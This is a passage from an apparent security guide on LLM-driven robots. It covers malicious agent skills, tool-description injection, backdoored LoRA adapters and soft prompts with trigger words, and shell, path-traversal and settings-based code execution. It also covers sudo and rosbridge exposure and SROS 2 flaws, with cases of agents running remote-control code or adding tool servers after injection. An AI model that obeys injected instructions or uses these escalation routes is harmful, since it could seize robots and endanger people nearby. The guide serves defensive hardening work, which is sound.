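Estimates of the campaign's size depend on when and how people counted. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and later raised its count to 824. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes the count of 824 to Bitdefender instead, out of more than 10,700 skills, which would be about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives a figure of at least 1,184. *Technical Report* (2026), which uses an older copy of the marketplace, lists 76 skills confirmed by hand and says this isn't the total.

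Unlike the robot experiments, these attacks were meant to run code on the host. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that 86% included instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. It classifies only 15 of the skills as privilege escalation. Most attackers evidently didn't need to escalate privileges, because an ordinary user's account already had access to the passwords and keys they wanted.

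The ClawHavoc malware was written for macOS and Windows, so it wouldn't run on a robot's Linux host. The campaign isn't evidence that anyone has gained root on a robot this way, but the method would apply to a robot that accepts third-party skills. If the agent can install software by itself, the attacker doesn't have to persuade a person, and the new software starts with whatever rights the installer has.

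Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Each tool server supplies its own descriptions, and the agent includes them in its queries to the model, so an attacker who writes one can give the model instructions about the other tools. If a builder adds a weather tool from an unknown supplier to a robot that already has a trusted navigation tool, the supplier could use the weather tool's description to tell the model to change every destination. This might work even if nobody asks about the weather.

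If someone else runs the server, they can change the descriptions after the builder has reviewed them. The builder should therefore keep a copy of the approved text and have the agent refuse any description that no longer matches it.

### The model's own weights

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds to every query. An attacker who influences the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The builder won't find the backdoor by reading queries, since the trigger may be an ordinary word.

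Robot builders often adapt a general model to their robot with a small add-on file, which they may download from a public site or have someone else train. Two studies put the backdoor in this file, so the attacker doesn't have to train a whole model.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) used a "soft prompt", a short series of learned numbers that the robot sends with each request. The attacker never touches the main model, which can stay on a central server. The paper tested seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on household tasks from VirtualHome. When the request contained a trigger word, the models produced the attacker's plan 97.3% to 100% of the time.

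The scoring is generous because it gives credit for each harmful step that appears. One malicious plan was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand, so a model that stopped after picking up the knife would score two-thirds. Al Nahian and colleagues also had a real robot arm on a wheeled base carry out such a plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, but this was a demonstration without a success rate.

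Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, put a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to a model's weights. They trained it on about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones, for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tested the backdoored models on a simple ROS 2 simulator and a Yahboom robot car. When a command contained the trigger, the robot turned left about 83% of the time on average, regardless of what the user had asked for. Xie and Wei-Kocsis don't state the number of trials or separate the car's results from the simulator's.

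In their first attempt, they trained the model to write the wrong movement in plain English. But when the software then prompted the model for the command in the structured format the robot needed, it reverted to the movement the user had requested. The backdoor worked once they trained the model on the structured commands. An attacker who wanted to run code would presumably have to train the model on calls to a code-running tool, which neither study tested.

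Normal testing is unlikely to reveal either backdoor. Without the trigger, Xie and Wei-Kocsis's models gave the right command more than 93% of the time, and Al Nahian and colleagues' models completed simulated chores about as often as models without a backdoor. Xie and Wei-Kocsis's trigger is an everyday phrase that an owner could use by accident. Al Nahian and colleagues generated unusual words as triggers, so an attacker would have to say or type them.

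Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried having a second language model compare each command with the user's request before the robot moved. This cut the attack success rate to about 20%, but increased the robot's response time from less than one second to eight or nine. That delay might be tolerable before a long errand, but not when someone tells the robot to stop.

The attacks in both studies left the original model unchanged, so checking that the model came from a reputable company would have missed them. The builder's list needs a separate entry for every adapter and soft prompt, with its source and the accounts on the robot that can replace its file.

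## Finding the tools and services that lead to root

Once a builder knows who can influence the agent's tool calls, the next step is to work out which calls could give an attacker root. For each tool, the builder needs to check whether anything in the call can be run as code, and what privileges the process running that code has.

A tool can let an attacker run code without giving them much access, or run with high privileges but be hard to misuse. If a calculator tool runs Python under an account with no access to files or devices, an attacker can run code through it, but that code can do little. A Wi-Fi tool that runs as root may only let an attacker change the network, provided it handles the network name and password as data and never executes them as commands.

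Arguments become code in four common ways.

### Code the model writes

Some tools exist to run code. In robotics the idea goes back to *Code as Policies* (2022), in which Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google had a language model write short Python programs to control robots. Given a few example instructions paired with code, the model wrote code for a new instruction. Its programs used loops, conditions and arithmetic to combine ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the robot. This let a robot handle requests that are awkward to express as fixed tool calls, such as spacing blocks evenly along a line.

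Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' software rejected it if it contained import statements, names starting with a double underscore, or calls to `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. These checks were a reasonable precaution in a laboratory, but they filter the code's text without restricting the process's permissions. The programs could also use NumPy, a numerical library that can read and write files.

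*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research team's tests of two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product let users build their own agents and give them a Python interpreter. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the computer hosting the agent, the model noted that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The product also had a debugging page that ran users' own tools directly, so a refusal from the model would not have stopped the testers.

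Other tools run code without appearing to. ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2, has a command that measures how often messages arrive on a topic. One option takes a Python expression for choosing which messages to count, and the command runs whatever expression it receives (CVE-2024-41148). Another ROS 1 tool, roslaunch, which starts groups of nodes, also runs expressions in some of the values it fills in before starting them (CVE-2024-39835). Both flaws affect ROS 1 through Noetic, its last release. Their CVE records appeared in July 2025, after official support for Noetic had ended.

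Someone who can type these commands can usually run Python anyway, so the flaws give them little extra access. The flaws matter more if a builder wraps the first command in a tool called "measure topic rate". The tool looks read-only, but a model that can fill in the filter can run code with the tool's privileges. A safe version would accept a field name, a comparison from a short list and a number, and do the comparison itself.

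If a robot needs programs written by the model, the builder can run them in a separate process that has no access to the host's files or network and can control the robot only through a few movement functions.

### Arguments pasted into a shell command

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands. Programmers often write most of a command in advance, then insert a value and pass the whole line to a shell. Suppose a robot's tool speaks a sentence aloud by adding it to the end of a command for a speech program. A shell treats certain punctuation as the end of one command and the start of the next, so the sentence could carry a second command. UniPwn was a fault of this kind, in which a Wi-Fi password could carry the second command.

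The fix is to start the speech program directly, without a shell, and pass the sentence as a single value. The speech program then receives the whole sentence, including punctuation, and no other program interprets it first.

A smaller problem remains, because many programs read a value that begins with a hyphen as an option. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes such a flaw in mcp-server-git, a tool server for the version-control program Git published by Anthropic, which created MCP. An attacker could supply an option where the tool expected an ordinary value. The paper classifies this as command injection, though the flaw's public record (CVE-2025-68144) describes the result more narrowly, as overwriting files. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2025.12.17. The paper recommends using a library function instead of a command where the function can do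 the same job.

The dangerous value can also come from a tool server instead of the model. A program called mcp-remote connects agents to tool servers on other computers, some of which ask the user to log in. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that mcp-remote took the address of the login page from the server and had the operating system open it without checking it. On Windows, the address went through a shell, and JFrog's researchers showed that a malicious server could use it to run any command. On Linux and macOS, the address didn't go through a shell, so an attacker could still start programs but had limited control over the values passed to them. JFrog thought full control might be possible there with more research.

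The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. Its severity rating of 9.6 out of 10 probably overstates what JFrog demonstrated for robots, since most robots run Linux. But one of JFrog's two scenarios fits robots well. An attacker on the same local network can intercept an unencrypted mcp-remote connection and answer in the server's place. JFrog considers this likely on local networks, where people tend to trust nearby servers.

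Some developers keep the shell and try to allow only safe commands. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, an assistant for fixing software bugs, had a terminal tool that accepted only listed commands, banned some of their options and blocked output redirection. The testers still ran their own code, because several permitted utilities can start other programs through little-known features. The developers had based the list on commands that the agent often used in benchmark tests, but frequent use doesn't show that a command is safe.

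*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concern the component that decides whether to allow a shell command by analyzing its text. The analysis attributes these 77 to one mistaken assumption, that a command's text is enough to determine what it will do.

A check inside a skill can also run too late to catch a dangerous command. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill that built a shell command from values supplied by the agent. In live tests, the agent's own shell interpreted the dangerous part of the command before any of the skill's code ran.

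### Files that another program runs

A tool that only saves files can also lead to code execution. For example, a tool might store a map under a name the model chooses. If the tool server doesn't check the name, the name can include a path to another folder, and the tool will save the map there. Security engineers call this path traversal. The misplaced file does nothing until another program runs it, as bashrunner did with the file that chat_go had saved on the G1.

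A robot has many places where an attacker could plant a file that later runs as code. Linux runs scripts from certain folders at startup or on a schedule, ROS 2 launch files can be Python programs, and Python loads modules from a list of folders. *AgentLens* (2026) lists a flaw in which an agent loads modules from its workspace without isolating them, so an attacker who can plant a file there can run code (CVE-2026-19058).

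A file that looks like data may contain code. Python's pickle format, which many machine-learning programs have used to store model weights, can include instructions that run when a program loads the file. *ACaM* (2026) reports that an unnamed agent loads such a file at startup. An attacker who can alter the file can run code without involving the language model.

Builders should check the format of any adapter they download, because a malicious adapter in a pickle file could run code on the host as well as change the model's answers. The safetensors format prevents the file from running code by storing the adapter's weights without any code.

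The files that make up the agent need particular protection because an attacker who can write to them can change what the agent does each time it starts, even after the injected text is gone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. All four had at least one serious flaw, a category that includes write access to the agent's core.

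The map tool could avoid the problem by choosing the file name itself, or by accepting only letters and digits. If it has to accept a path, it should follow any links to find the file's final location, then check that the location is inside the maps folder. This check has to be thorough, as a second flaw in mcp-server-git shows. An administrator could restrict the server to one repository, or collection of code, but the server didn't properly check that the caller's path was inside it (CVE-2025-68145).

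File permissions help even if the check fails. If the *tools* account can write only to the maps folder, and no program runs or loads code from there, a bad file name does little harm.

### Settings that name a program

When an agent and a tool server are on the same computer, the agent often starts the server itself and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output, an arrangement MCP calls stdio. The agent's settings must therefore contain a command for starting each server. The security company Cantina traces how MCP's official Python library passes this command to the function that creates a new process.

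That is fine as long as only the builder can write the settings. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 products, three of them unnamed, in which an attacker could supply the command. Most of them accepted any command through a page or request for adding a tool server. On LangFlow, a tool for building agents, an attacker could do this without an account. DocsGPT and LettaAI showed users only the option to connect to a remote server, but the software behind the page still accepted a request to start a local one.

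Upsonic and Flowise had tried to prevent this by permitting only certain programs. OX Security got past both lists, because some of the permitted programs have options that run other commands. Eykholt and colleagues found the same weakness in the terminal tool. Upsonic responded to OX Security's finding by adding a warning for users.

The case most like a robot's is that of Windsurf, a coding assistant. Hidden instructions in a malicious web page led its agent to add a new tool server to its own settings, and Windsurf started the server without any further action from the user (CVE-2026-30615). Several other coding assistants asked the user to approve the change first, though OX Security points out that a user might approve it without knowing what it did. A robot that can edit its own list of tool servers can use a tool that writes text files to run programs.

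OX considers this a fault in MCP itself, but the maintainers disagree. SecurityWeek reports that the common reply from the companies OX contacted, including Anthropic, was that the behavior was by design. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* defends the design on the grounds that a malicious tool server can already run any code, because starting a server means running its code. The policy adds that stdio is not a sandbox, and that anyone who runs tool servers with reduced rights is responsible for enforcing the boundary. OX objects that the command runs even when it fails to start a working tool server, and that developers get no warning.

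The maintainers are right that the function has to be able to start programs, and the library can't distinguish a useful server from a harmful one. A built-in list of trusted commands probably wouldn't have helped much, since such lists failed in Upsonic and Flowise. But OX found the same mistake in so many products that developers evidently don't think of this setting as a command line. A clearer warning in the library might have prevented some of those flaws.

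Whoever is at fault, anyone who can write this setting can run programs on the robot with the agent's rights. The builder can install each tool server in advance and give it a short identifier, so that a request can include an identifier but not a command. Root should own the file that matches identifiers to commands, and the agent's account should not be able to change it. Any other setting that names a program, such as a script to run when the battery is low, needs the same protection.

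### How common these faults are

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms connected with language models and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. Each advisory carries labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software faults, and the researchers counted how often each label appeared.

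He and colleagues made a similar count for MCP alone. They kept 24 of the 119 public records containing the term, after removing duplicates, incomplete entries and the many records in which "MCP" meant something else.

Neither study uses the four types described above, but some of their categories are close.

| Fault type | Nearest label in Shifat and colleagues (295 advisories) | Nearest category in He and colleagues (24 flaws) |
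|---|---|---|
| Tool runs text as code | Code injection: 24 | Remote code execution: 4 |
| Argument pasted into a shell command | Command injection: 22; operating-system command injection: 19 | Command injection: 7 |
| File written to the wrong place | Path traversal: 18 | Path traversal: 5 |
| Setting that names a program | No separate label | No separate category |

An advisory can carry several labels, so adding the two command-injection figures could count some twice. Shifat and colleagues also found 22 cases of unsafe deserialization, the fault behind the pickle file in *ACaM*, although that label also covers data received over a network. Flaws in settings that specify a program are scattered among the other categories. For example, He and colleagues attribute one in the chat program LibreChat, which OX also lists, to inadequate access control.

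Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding fault specific to language models. But two of them read a random sample of 100 advisories and judged that 20 involved a model with too much autonomy or too many permissions, and 18 involved prompt injection. Some advisories fell into more than one category. A study by He and colleagues traces 18 of its 24 flaws to software that passed on input without checking it properly. This is mildly good news for robot builders, since programmers have known how to fix most of these faults for decades.

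Both studies count published reports, so they don't show how likely a particular tool is to be vulnerable. Large scans give a better estimate. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* flagged 848 skills, 1.74% of those it examined, because they appeared to pass the agent's input to a shell or a code interpreter. A closer check confirmed that 315 of the flagged skills, about 37%, were exploitable. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) scanned 39,884 tool-server code repositories and found 67 servers with previously unknown flaws, all of which now have CVE numbers.

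These rates are far below the 26% of skills that *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged, but that study also looked for many other kinds of vulnerability. It put 11.8% of skills in its privilege escalation category, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). Only about a third of the skills flagged in the more recent scan proved exploitable, so 11.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of skills that can give an attacker root.

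Published advisories reveal little about which account a vulnerable program runs under, because they describe the program's code, and whoever installs the program chooses the account. OX Security gives "Full System Compromise" as an impact of every flaw on its list, but most of its descriptions state that the attacker's commands run with the vulnerable program's privileges. If that program runs under a restricted account, the attacker may still be far from controlling the system.

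### Why robot software runs as root

Developers often start running everything as root because of hardware permissions. Linux represents a serial port, camera or motor interface as a file, which an ordinary account may not have permission to open. A developer who gets a "permission denied" error can get past it by running the program as root, and may leave it that way. A better fix is to add the program's account to a group with access to the device, or to write a rule that grants the account access whenever Linux detects the device.

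Timing is another common reason for running robot software as root. The program that keeps a walking robot balanced may have to send motor commands hundreds of times a second, and a late command can make the robot fall. Linux can give the program real-time priority, which lets it run ahead of ordinary programs. By default, Linux reserves this priority for privileged programs, because a faulty program that has it can freeze everything else. An administrator can let one account use real-time priority without giving it any of root's other powers.

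Joining a Wi-Fi network or activating the connection to the motor controllers changes settings for the whole computer, so Linux restricts that as well. A builder can give a program one part of root's power, such as the right to configure networks. Linux calls these parts capabilities, but they are different from the file references Hardy proposed. Some are so broad that a program holding one can easily gain the rest, so a builder has to look up what each one permits. If the robot needs to configure its motor connection only once, a small program can do this at startup and exit before the agent begins.

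Updates are harder to separate from root because installing system software replaces files that root runs. Many installation packages also include scripts that run as root. An update tool therefore shouldn't accept a package or a download address from the model. It can instead trigger a separate updater that checks for a new release and rejects any package without the builder's digital signature.

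Programs often run as root because nobody chose another account for them. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd starts the background services, and it runs a system service as root unless the service's configuration names another account. A builder who starts the motor driver, rosbridge and the tool server from one such service may therefore give all three root when only the motor driver had a reason to need it. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, can have a similar problem if they hold rights over the host.

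### From an ordinary account to root

Moving the tool server to an ordinary account helps only if that account has no easy way to become root.

The easiest way to root is through sudo, a program that lets authorized users run commands as root. It normally asks for a password, but a robot may have no keyboard and may need to restart a service or change networks with nobody present, so builders sometimes turn off the password requirement. Any code that runs under the account can then become root with one command. Eykholt and colleagues describe this risk for OpenClaw, which typically runs with the rights of the person using it. Without a password on sudo, the agent can install system updates, but an attacker who has taken it over can also change users' passwords and keep control of the computer.

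An administrator can limit sudo to particular commands. This is better, but it can fail in the same way as the lists of permitted commands described above, because many ordinary programs, including some text editors, can start other programs. If the permitted command is a script, the account must also not be able to change it.

A root helper service, a small program that runs as root and performs one privileged job for ordinary programs, is usually a safer choice. On the example robot, the tool server could keep running under the *tools* account, without root, and ask a helper to join a Wi-Fi network. The helper would accept a network name and a password, check both, and join the network.

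However, the helper is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and a carelessly written one lets other programs use its privileges. If it accepts commands, every program that can contact it effectively has root. A helper that accepts the path of a script is nearly as dangerous, and bashrunner did not require a path.

For each helper, a builder needs to know which accounts can send it requests and which can change the files it runs. Folder permissions matter as well as file permissions, because on Linux an account that can write to a folder can usually delete a file there and put another in its place, even without permission to edit the original. A maintenance script owned by root is therefore not safe in a folder that *tools* can write to.

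The builder should check ROS nodes that run as root in the same way. A node that loads a file named in one of its parameters, or starts a program when it receives a service request, is a helper even if nobody designed it to be one.

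## Restricting access to the robot's message network

An attacker may be able to move a robot without root access, or even an account on the host, because any program that can join the ROS graph on a default ROS 2 network can send the same messages as the robot's own nodes. Even after removing root access from every tool, a builder still has to decide which programs may send which messages.

### What a program can do once it joins

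When ROS 2's security features are off, a new node can join the DDS network and publish speeds, call services or request parameter changes without credentials. A node that receives a request cannot reliably identify the sender. DDS also sends messages unencrypted by default, so someone who captures the traffic can read them without joining the network.

Linux accounts offer little protection here. On the example robot, the kernel can stop the *tools* account from using the cable to the motor controller, but it doesn't examine the ROS messages that *tools* sends. An attacker running code under that account can publish a speed, and the motor driver, another confused deputy, which runs under *ros*, will pass it to the controller.

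In ROS 2, a domain ID is a number that a builder gives to a group of nodes, which then exchange messages only with nodes that have the same number. A namespace is a prefix on the names of nodes and topics. Both prevent accidental mix-ups between robots, but neither controls access, because a program can choose its own domain ID and namespace. Xia, Gao and Shi (2025), in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, tested this in a simulated office where a delivery robot could open two doors and a cleaning robot could not. The attacker controlled the cleaning robot, whose software started a new node with the doors' domain ID and namespace, imitated another sender, and took control of a door.

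If all the nodes run on one computer, the builder can configure ROS 2 to look for other nodes only on that computer. Other computers on the network then can't find the nodes, but any program on the same computer still can.

### What rosbridge adds

To join the ROS graph, an attacker normally needs ROS or DDS software and a network that carries DDS traffic. If rosbridge is running, a web connection to it is enough. Rosbridge relays all clients' messages through its own ROS node, so the robot's other nodes can't tell clients apart.

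The attacker doesn't need to know the robot beforehand. ROS Index's *rosapi* describes a companion package with services that list the robot's topics, services and action servers and manage its parameters. The ROS MCP Server also guides a model through this kind of discovery, and an attacker in control of the agent would get the same help. In one demonstration, Claude worked out an industrial robot's custom message types by itself, tested the gripper and found the cause of a fault.

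Rosbridge's developers removed its authentication feature from the ROS 2 version in August 2021, according to the changelog from ROS (2025). The feature depended on a package that nobody maintained for ROS 2, few people used it, and it was holding up new releases. The changelog lists no replacement up to version 2.3.0, from May 2025. The launch options in ROS Index's *rosbridge_server*, which cover an older version, don't include one either. Rosbridge had reached version 2.7.1 by August 2026, so builders would need to check the notes for the release they have installed.

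Encryption is available but off by default. Turning it on hides the messages from eavesdroppers and lets clients verify the server, but it doesn't let the server identify the client.

Rosbridge can also filter topics, services and parameters by name. All three filters are blank by default, and rosbridge doesn't check anything against a blank filter. A builder who leaves a list empty in the hope of blocking everything would therefore let everything through. According to ROS, a contributor made open access the default in January 2017, after seeing no topics and thinking something was broken.

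The filters are also rather coarse. A single list controls both reading and publishing on topics, so a builder can't use it to give an agent read-only access to a topic. Rosbridge has supported actions since October 2024, but ROS Index lists no filter for them, so the builder should test whether a restricted client can still send navigation goals.

If the tool server runs on the robot, the builder can make rosbridge accept connections only from the same computer. If it runs elsewhere, a separate program in front of rosbridge can authenticate each client before passing on its messages. A newer alternative is the web connection that *rclnodejs*, a JavaScript library for ROS 2, added in May 2026. Unlike rosbridge, it exposes only the operations the builder has declared and rejects everything else before any ROS 2 function runs, according to the release announcement, *Rclnodejs 2.0.0* (2026).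 Schott and Srinivasan (2026) propose a framework for reaching robots over long distances that includes authentication and authorization. Both are too recent to have much of a security record, but refusing undeclared operations is a better default for an agent.

### How a message becomes code on the host

A message can also give its sender root access to the host if a privileged node runs part of the message as code, as one did on the Unitree Go2.

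NVD describes the flaw, CVE-2026-27509, in Go2 firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 and in firmware 1.1.11 on the EDU model. A program on the robot accepts Python code in a DDS message, saves it to disk and assigns it to a button on the robot's handheld controller. It doesn't check who sent the message, so anyone on the same network can supply the code. When someone presses the button, the code runs as root. The assignment survives a reboot, so the attacker can leave long before anyone presses the button.

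The attacker needs no password, language model or existing access to the host. An agent that can publish on any topic could presumably send the same message after a prompt injection, although NVD's record doesn't describe such an attack. The agent's builder might not have realized that a publishing tool meant for moving the robot could also install software.

Authentication would have blocked unknown senders, and restricting who could publish on that topic would also have blocked an agent that had no need to use it. SROS 2, the ROS 2 security tools, can provide both protections on robots whose software supports it. Running the saved code under a restricted account, which the operating system must provide, would have limited the damage any sender could do. NVD's record lists no fixed firmware version.

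### How SROS 2 identifies and restricts nodes

SROS 2 starts with a certificate authority, which is a key pair that the robot's owner uses to sign all the other security files. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the owner then uses the SROS 2 command-line tools to create an identity for each node, made up of a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name. Other nodes trust the certificate because the authority has signed it.

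The owner also writes two files of rules. A governance file covers the whole domain, including whether unidentified programs may join and whether DDS encrypts messages. A permission file lists which topics a particular node may publish to and which it may subscribe to. The authority signs both files. Editing a file invalidates its signature, so a node can't gain access to another topic by changing its own permission file.

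SROS 2 keeps a node's key, certificate and rules in a folder called a security enclave. When the node starts, SROS 2 checks these files and passes them to DDS, which creates a participant to represent the node on the network. Participants verify each other's certificates before they exchange messages.

DDS, rather than the node, enforces the permissions. As Deng and colleagues explain, a node can still call the function for publishing on any topic, but DDS rejects the attempt if the permission file doesn't allow it. This is useful for an agent because the restriction doesn't depend on the model's behavior or the tool's code.

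Nodes with the same configuration may share one participant and therefore the same permissions. If a builder runs the agent's tools and the motor driver in one process, the tools could get the motor driver's permissions, so the tool server needs its own process and enclave.

The builder also has to run SROS 2 in enforcing mode, because in permissive mode a node without security files starts without protection. The builder must also set the governance file to reject unauthenticated participants, or an attacker could join without a certificate.

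### A permission set for an agent

Suppose the example robot's agent should be able to look through the camera and send the robot to places, but not drive the wheels itself. The builder could replace rosbridge with a tool server that is itself a ROS node, and give that node these permissions:

| Part of the ROS graph | What the tool server may do |
|---|---|
| Camera images | Subscribe, but not publish |
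| Navigation action | Send goals, receive progress and results, and cancel goals |
| Speed commands | Nothing |
| Other nodes' parameters | Nothing |
| Log messages | Publish its own |
| Everything else | Nothing |

The ban on publishing images stops a hijacked agent from sending other nodes false images. The ban on changing parameters matters as much as the ban on speed commands, because an agent that could raise the navigation node's top speed could make the robot drive faster without publishing a speed command. Permission to cancel goals carries a small risk, because a ROS 2 cancel request can also stop journeys that someone else requested.

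The other nodes need permission files too. Only the navigation software, and perhaps a joystick for the owner, should be able to publish speed commands to the motor driver.

ROS 2 carries services and actions as DDS topics, so one navigation action needs several entries in the permissions file. Nodes also open a few channels by default, such as the one for log messages, and the builder may have to add some of these before the node will work. Xia and colleagues wrote a program that reads a package's source code and lists the topics it will create. They built it to find packages that use the same topic names by accident, but it could also help the builder write the permissions file. It found 92.6% of 539 topics they had identified by hand, so the builder would still need to check for missing ones.

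SROS 2 can be awkward to use, and its main burden is probably the time it takes the robot's builder. In a project from December 2022 to April 2023, the American research institute SwRI found that many ROS 2 tools were difficult and unintuitive with security on. SROS 2 seems to need little extra computing power. Deng and colleagues measured no significant increase in processor use on their TurtleBots when they enabled it.

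If the agent has to go through rosbridge, these permissions belong to rosbridge's enclave, and every client shares them. If an owner's web page has a virtual joystick, for example, the enclave needs permission to publish speeds, and the agent gets that permission too. The builder can avoid this by running a second copy of rosbridge for the agent, with its own enclave, and blocking the agent from connecting to the first.

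A permission file restricts topics by name but doesn't check the contents of messages. The agent above could still send the robot to the top of a staircase, so a validator has to check each destination and set any speed limits.

### Known weaknesses in SROS 2

Deng and colleagues built a formal model of communication in ROS 2 and used a program to search it for states that broke the system's security rules. They found four flaws in the three ROS 2 releases they examined. In their scenario, several robots work together and one belongs to the attacker, who can read that robot's keys but can't forge new ones.

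One flaw in SROS 2 is that when the owner changes a robot's permissions, the old permission file is replaced but its signature stays valid. A robot that has saved a copy can load it again. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot received permissions for one zone at a time and kept every file. It could eventually close the automatic doors in every zone and block the other robots.

Another flaw with a similar result is that DDS reads permissions only when a participant starts, so a malicious robot can keep its old permissions by not restarting the node. In a simulated campus, Deng and colleagues used this flaw to report false positions for another robot, and the central planner sent that robot into obstacles. In tests with three physical TurtleBots, the victim hit walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the victim stopped working because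 its sensor readings contradicted the planner's instructions.

The other two flaws leak information. Default settings signed some network data without encrypting it, exposing which nodes used which topics. Permission files in many official example projects also described other nodes' access in plain text, which any robot holding the file could read.

The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the findings, but their fix was limited. The project's website, *Secure SROS2* (2022), reports that the suggested fix, certificate revocation, was added to the development version of ROS 2 in July 2022, and the paper's abstract also describes the mitigation as implemented. According to the body of the paper, however, the maintainers had added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, and there was no complete or automatic solution. Community patches for the unencrypted data existed, but ROS 2 had not adopted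 them when Deng and colleagues wrote.

One proposed remedy is a Python library that encrypts each message for chosen recipients. It added about 4 milliseconds to each message and raised processor use in a navigation task from 42.5% to 62.9%. That overhead may be acceptable for sending destinations and status reports, but it could be too much for a small computer that is already busy.

Someone building a robot with an agent can't safely start with broad permissions and tighten them later, because an attacker who copied the first permission file could reuse it. It's safer to begin with narrow permissions and a short expiry date because, as Xia and colleagues note, nobody can change the date once the file has been distributed.

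Xia and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loose connection between an enclave and the program that uses it. Any node with an accepted name can load an enclave's files. A malicious node can also start a second node under a different enclave, and the second node doesn't inherit the first one's restrictions. This gives the attacker more access only if the malicious program can obtain the other enclave's files.

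Linux file permissions can prevent that on a single robot. The *tools* account should be able to read only its own enclave. The ROS nodes on the example robot all run under *ros*, so each can read the others' keys. A builder who adds a ROS package from an unfamiliar developer should give it a separate account. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers.

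When several nodes have permission to publish on a topic, a subscriber also can't tell which one sent a given message. In a simulation with Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, Xia and colleagues published false positions on a topic shared by many Autoware programs, and the car's estimate of its location drifted from its true position. They also found that an Autoware node copied protected diagnostic data to a second, public topic. A builder who protects a topic therefore has to check where its subscribers send the data.

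ROS1-bridge, a program separate from rosbridge, can undo this protection because it passes messages between ROS 2 and the older ROS 1, which has no comparable security. Xia and colleagues showed that a node without permission for a ROS 2 camera topic could start a ROS 1 node, then use the bridge to get the images and send commands to the camera.

Xia and colleagues reported the loose enclaves, the escalation between nodes and the misuse of ROS1-bridge to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged the concerns and discussed them at a Project Management Committee meeting. Xia and colleagues report no fix. Until there is one, builders can use separate accounts and remove ROS1-bridge as precautions.

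### Valid identities in the wrong hands

SROS 2 can confirm that a message came from the tool server's enclave, but not whether the owner or an attacker caused the server to send it. If a sign in the camera's view causes the model to choose a new destination, DDS delivers the navigation goal because it has a valid identity and an allowed topic. The permission set limits the damage by preventing the hijacked agent from publishing speed commands, but it doesn't detect the hijacking.

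Sensor data has the same problem. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) took over a Franka robot arm even though SROS 2 was switched on. Their malicious code ran alongside the robot's software without root access or stolen keys, as it might if a builder installed a tampered package. It changed messages before SROS 2 protected them, so SROS 2 authenticated and encrypted the false data as usual.

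The arm's task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. In all 200 runs, 100 with SROS 2 and 100 without it, the arm carried out the attackers' movements while the operator's screen showed the normal task. Shen and colleagues also tested four automatic detectors on the false joint readings. The best, which had learned how real readings change over time, caught only 13% of the attacks. The researchers built the detectors themselves, so a commercial product might do better. They also assumed that nobody was watching the arm through an independent camera.

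The ROS 2 developers acknowledged and discussed this finding too. Shen and colleagues propose that a secure chip at the sensor sign each measurement as it is taken, and include a counter so that old measurements can't be reused. Malicious code on the host could then not invent readings. It could still alter commands on their way to the arm, although the operator would have a better chance of noticing. Physical limits on the arm's motion would help in either case.

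### What root can do with the keys

An enclave's keys are files on the host, so an attacker with root can read them and impersonate every node whose enclave is stored there, including the navigation software that is allowed to publish speeds.

An attacker who has copied the robot's keys can still rejoin the graph after the owner has cleaned the robot, by loading the keys on another computer that can reach the robot's network. This works until the certificates expire or the owner revokes them. A security chip can prevent an attacker from copying the keys, but an attacker with root can still use them through the chip while in control of the host.

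The certificate authority's private key needs the most protection, because anyone who has it can create new identities with any permissions. The SROS 2 tools store this key in the same main folder as the enclaves, so a builder who copies the whole folder to the robot exposes the key to any attacker who gains root. The robot needs only the enclaves for its own nodes, and the private key should stay on a computer that the robot can't reach.

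## Designing tools and permission checks

On the example robot, SROS 2 can stop the tool server from publishing speed commands, but it will still deliver any navigation goal that a hijacked agent sends. The builder can restrict those goals through the design of the tools, which determines which requests the model can make, and through a validator, which is ordinary code that accepts or rejects each tool call before it runs.

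### Three tools for the same errand

Suppose people will tell the robot which room to go to. The builder could give the agent any of three tools that can handle this, but they would give a hijacked agent very different powers. With a shell tool, the model writes the command that sends a navigation goal. A generic ROS tool publishes any message on any topic. A typed tool accepts only the kinds of value that the builder has defined, in this case one room name from a list.

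| Tool | What the model supplies | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | A command | Anything the tool server's account can do, including reading files, contacting other computers and looking for a way to root |
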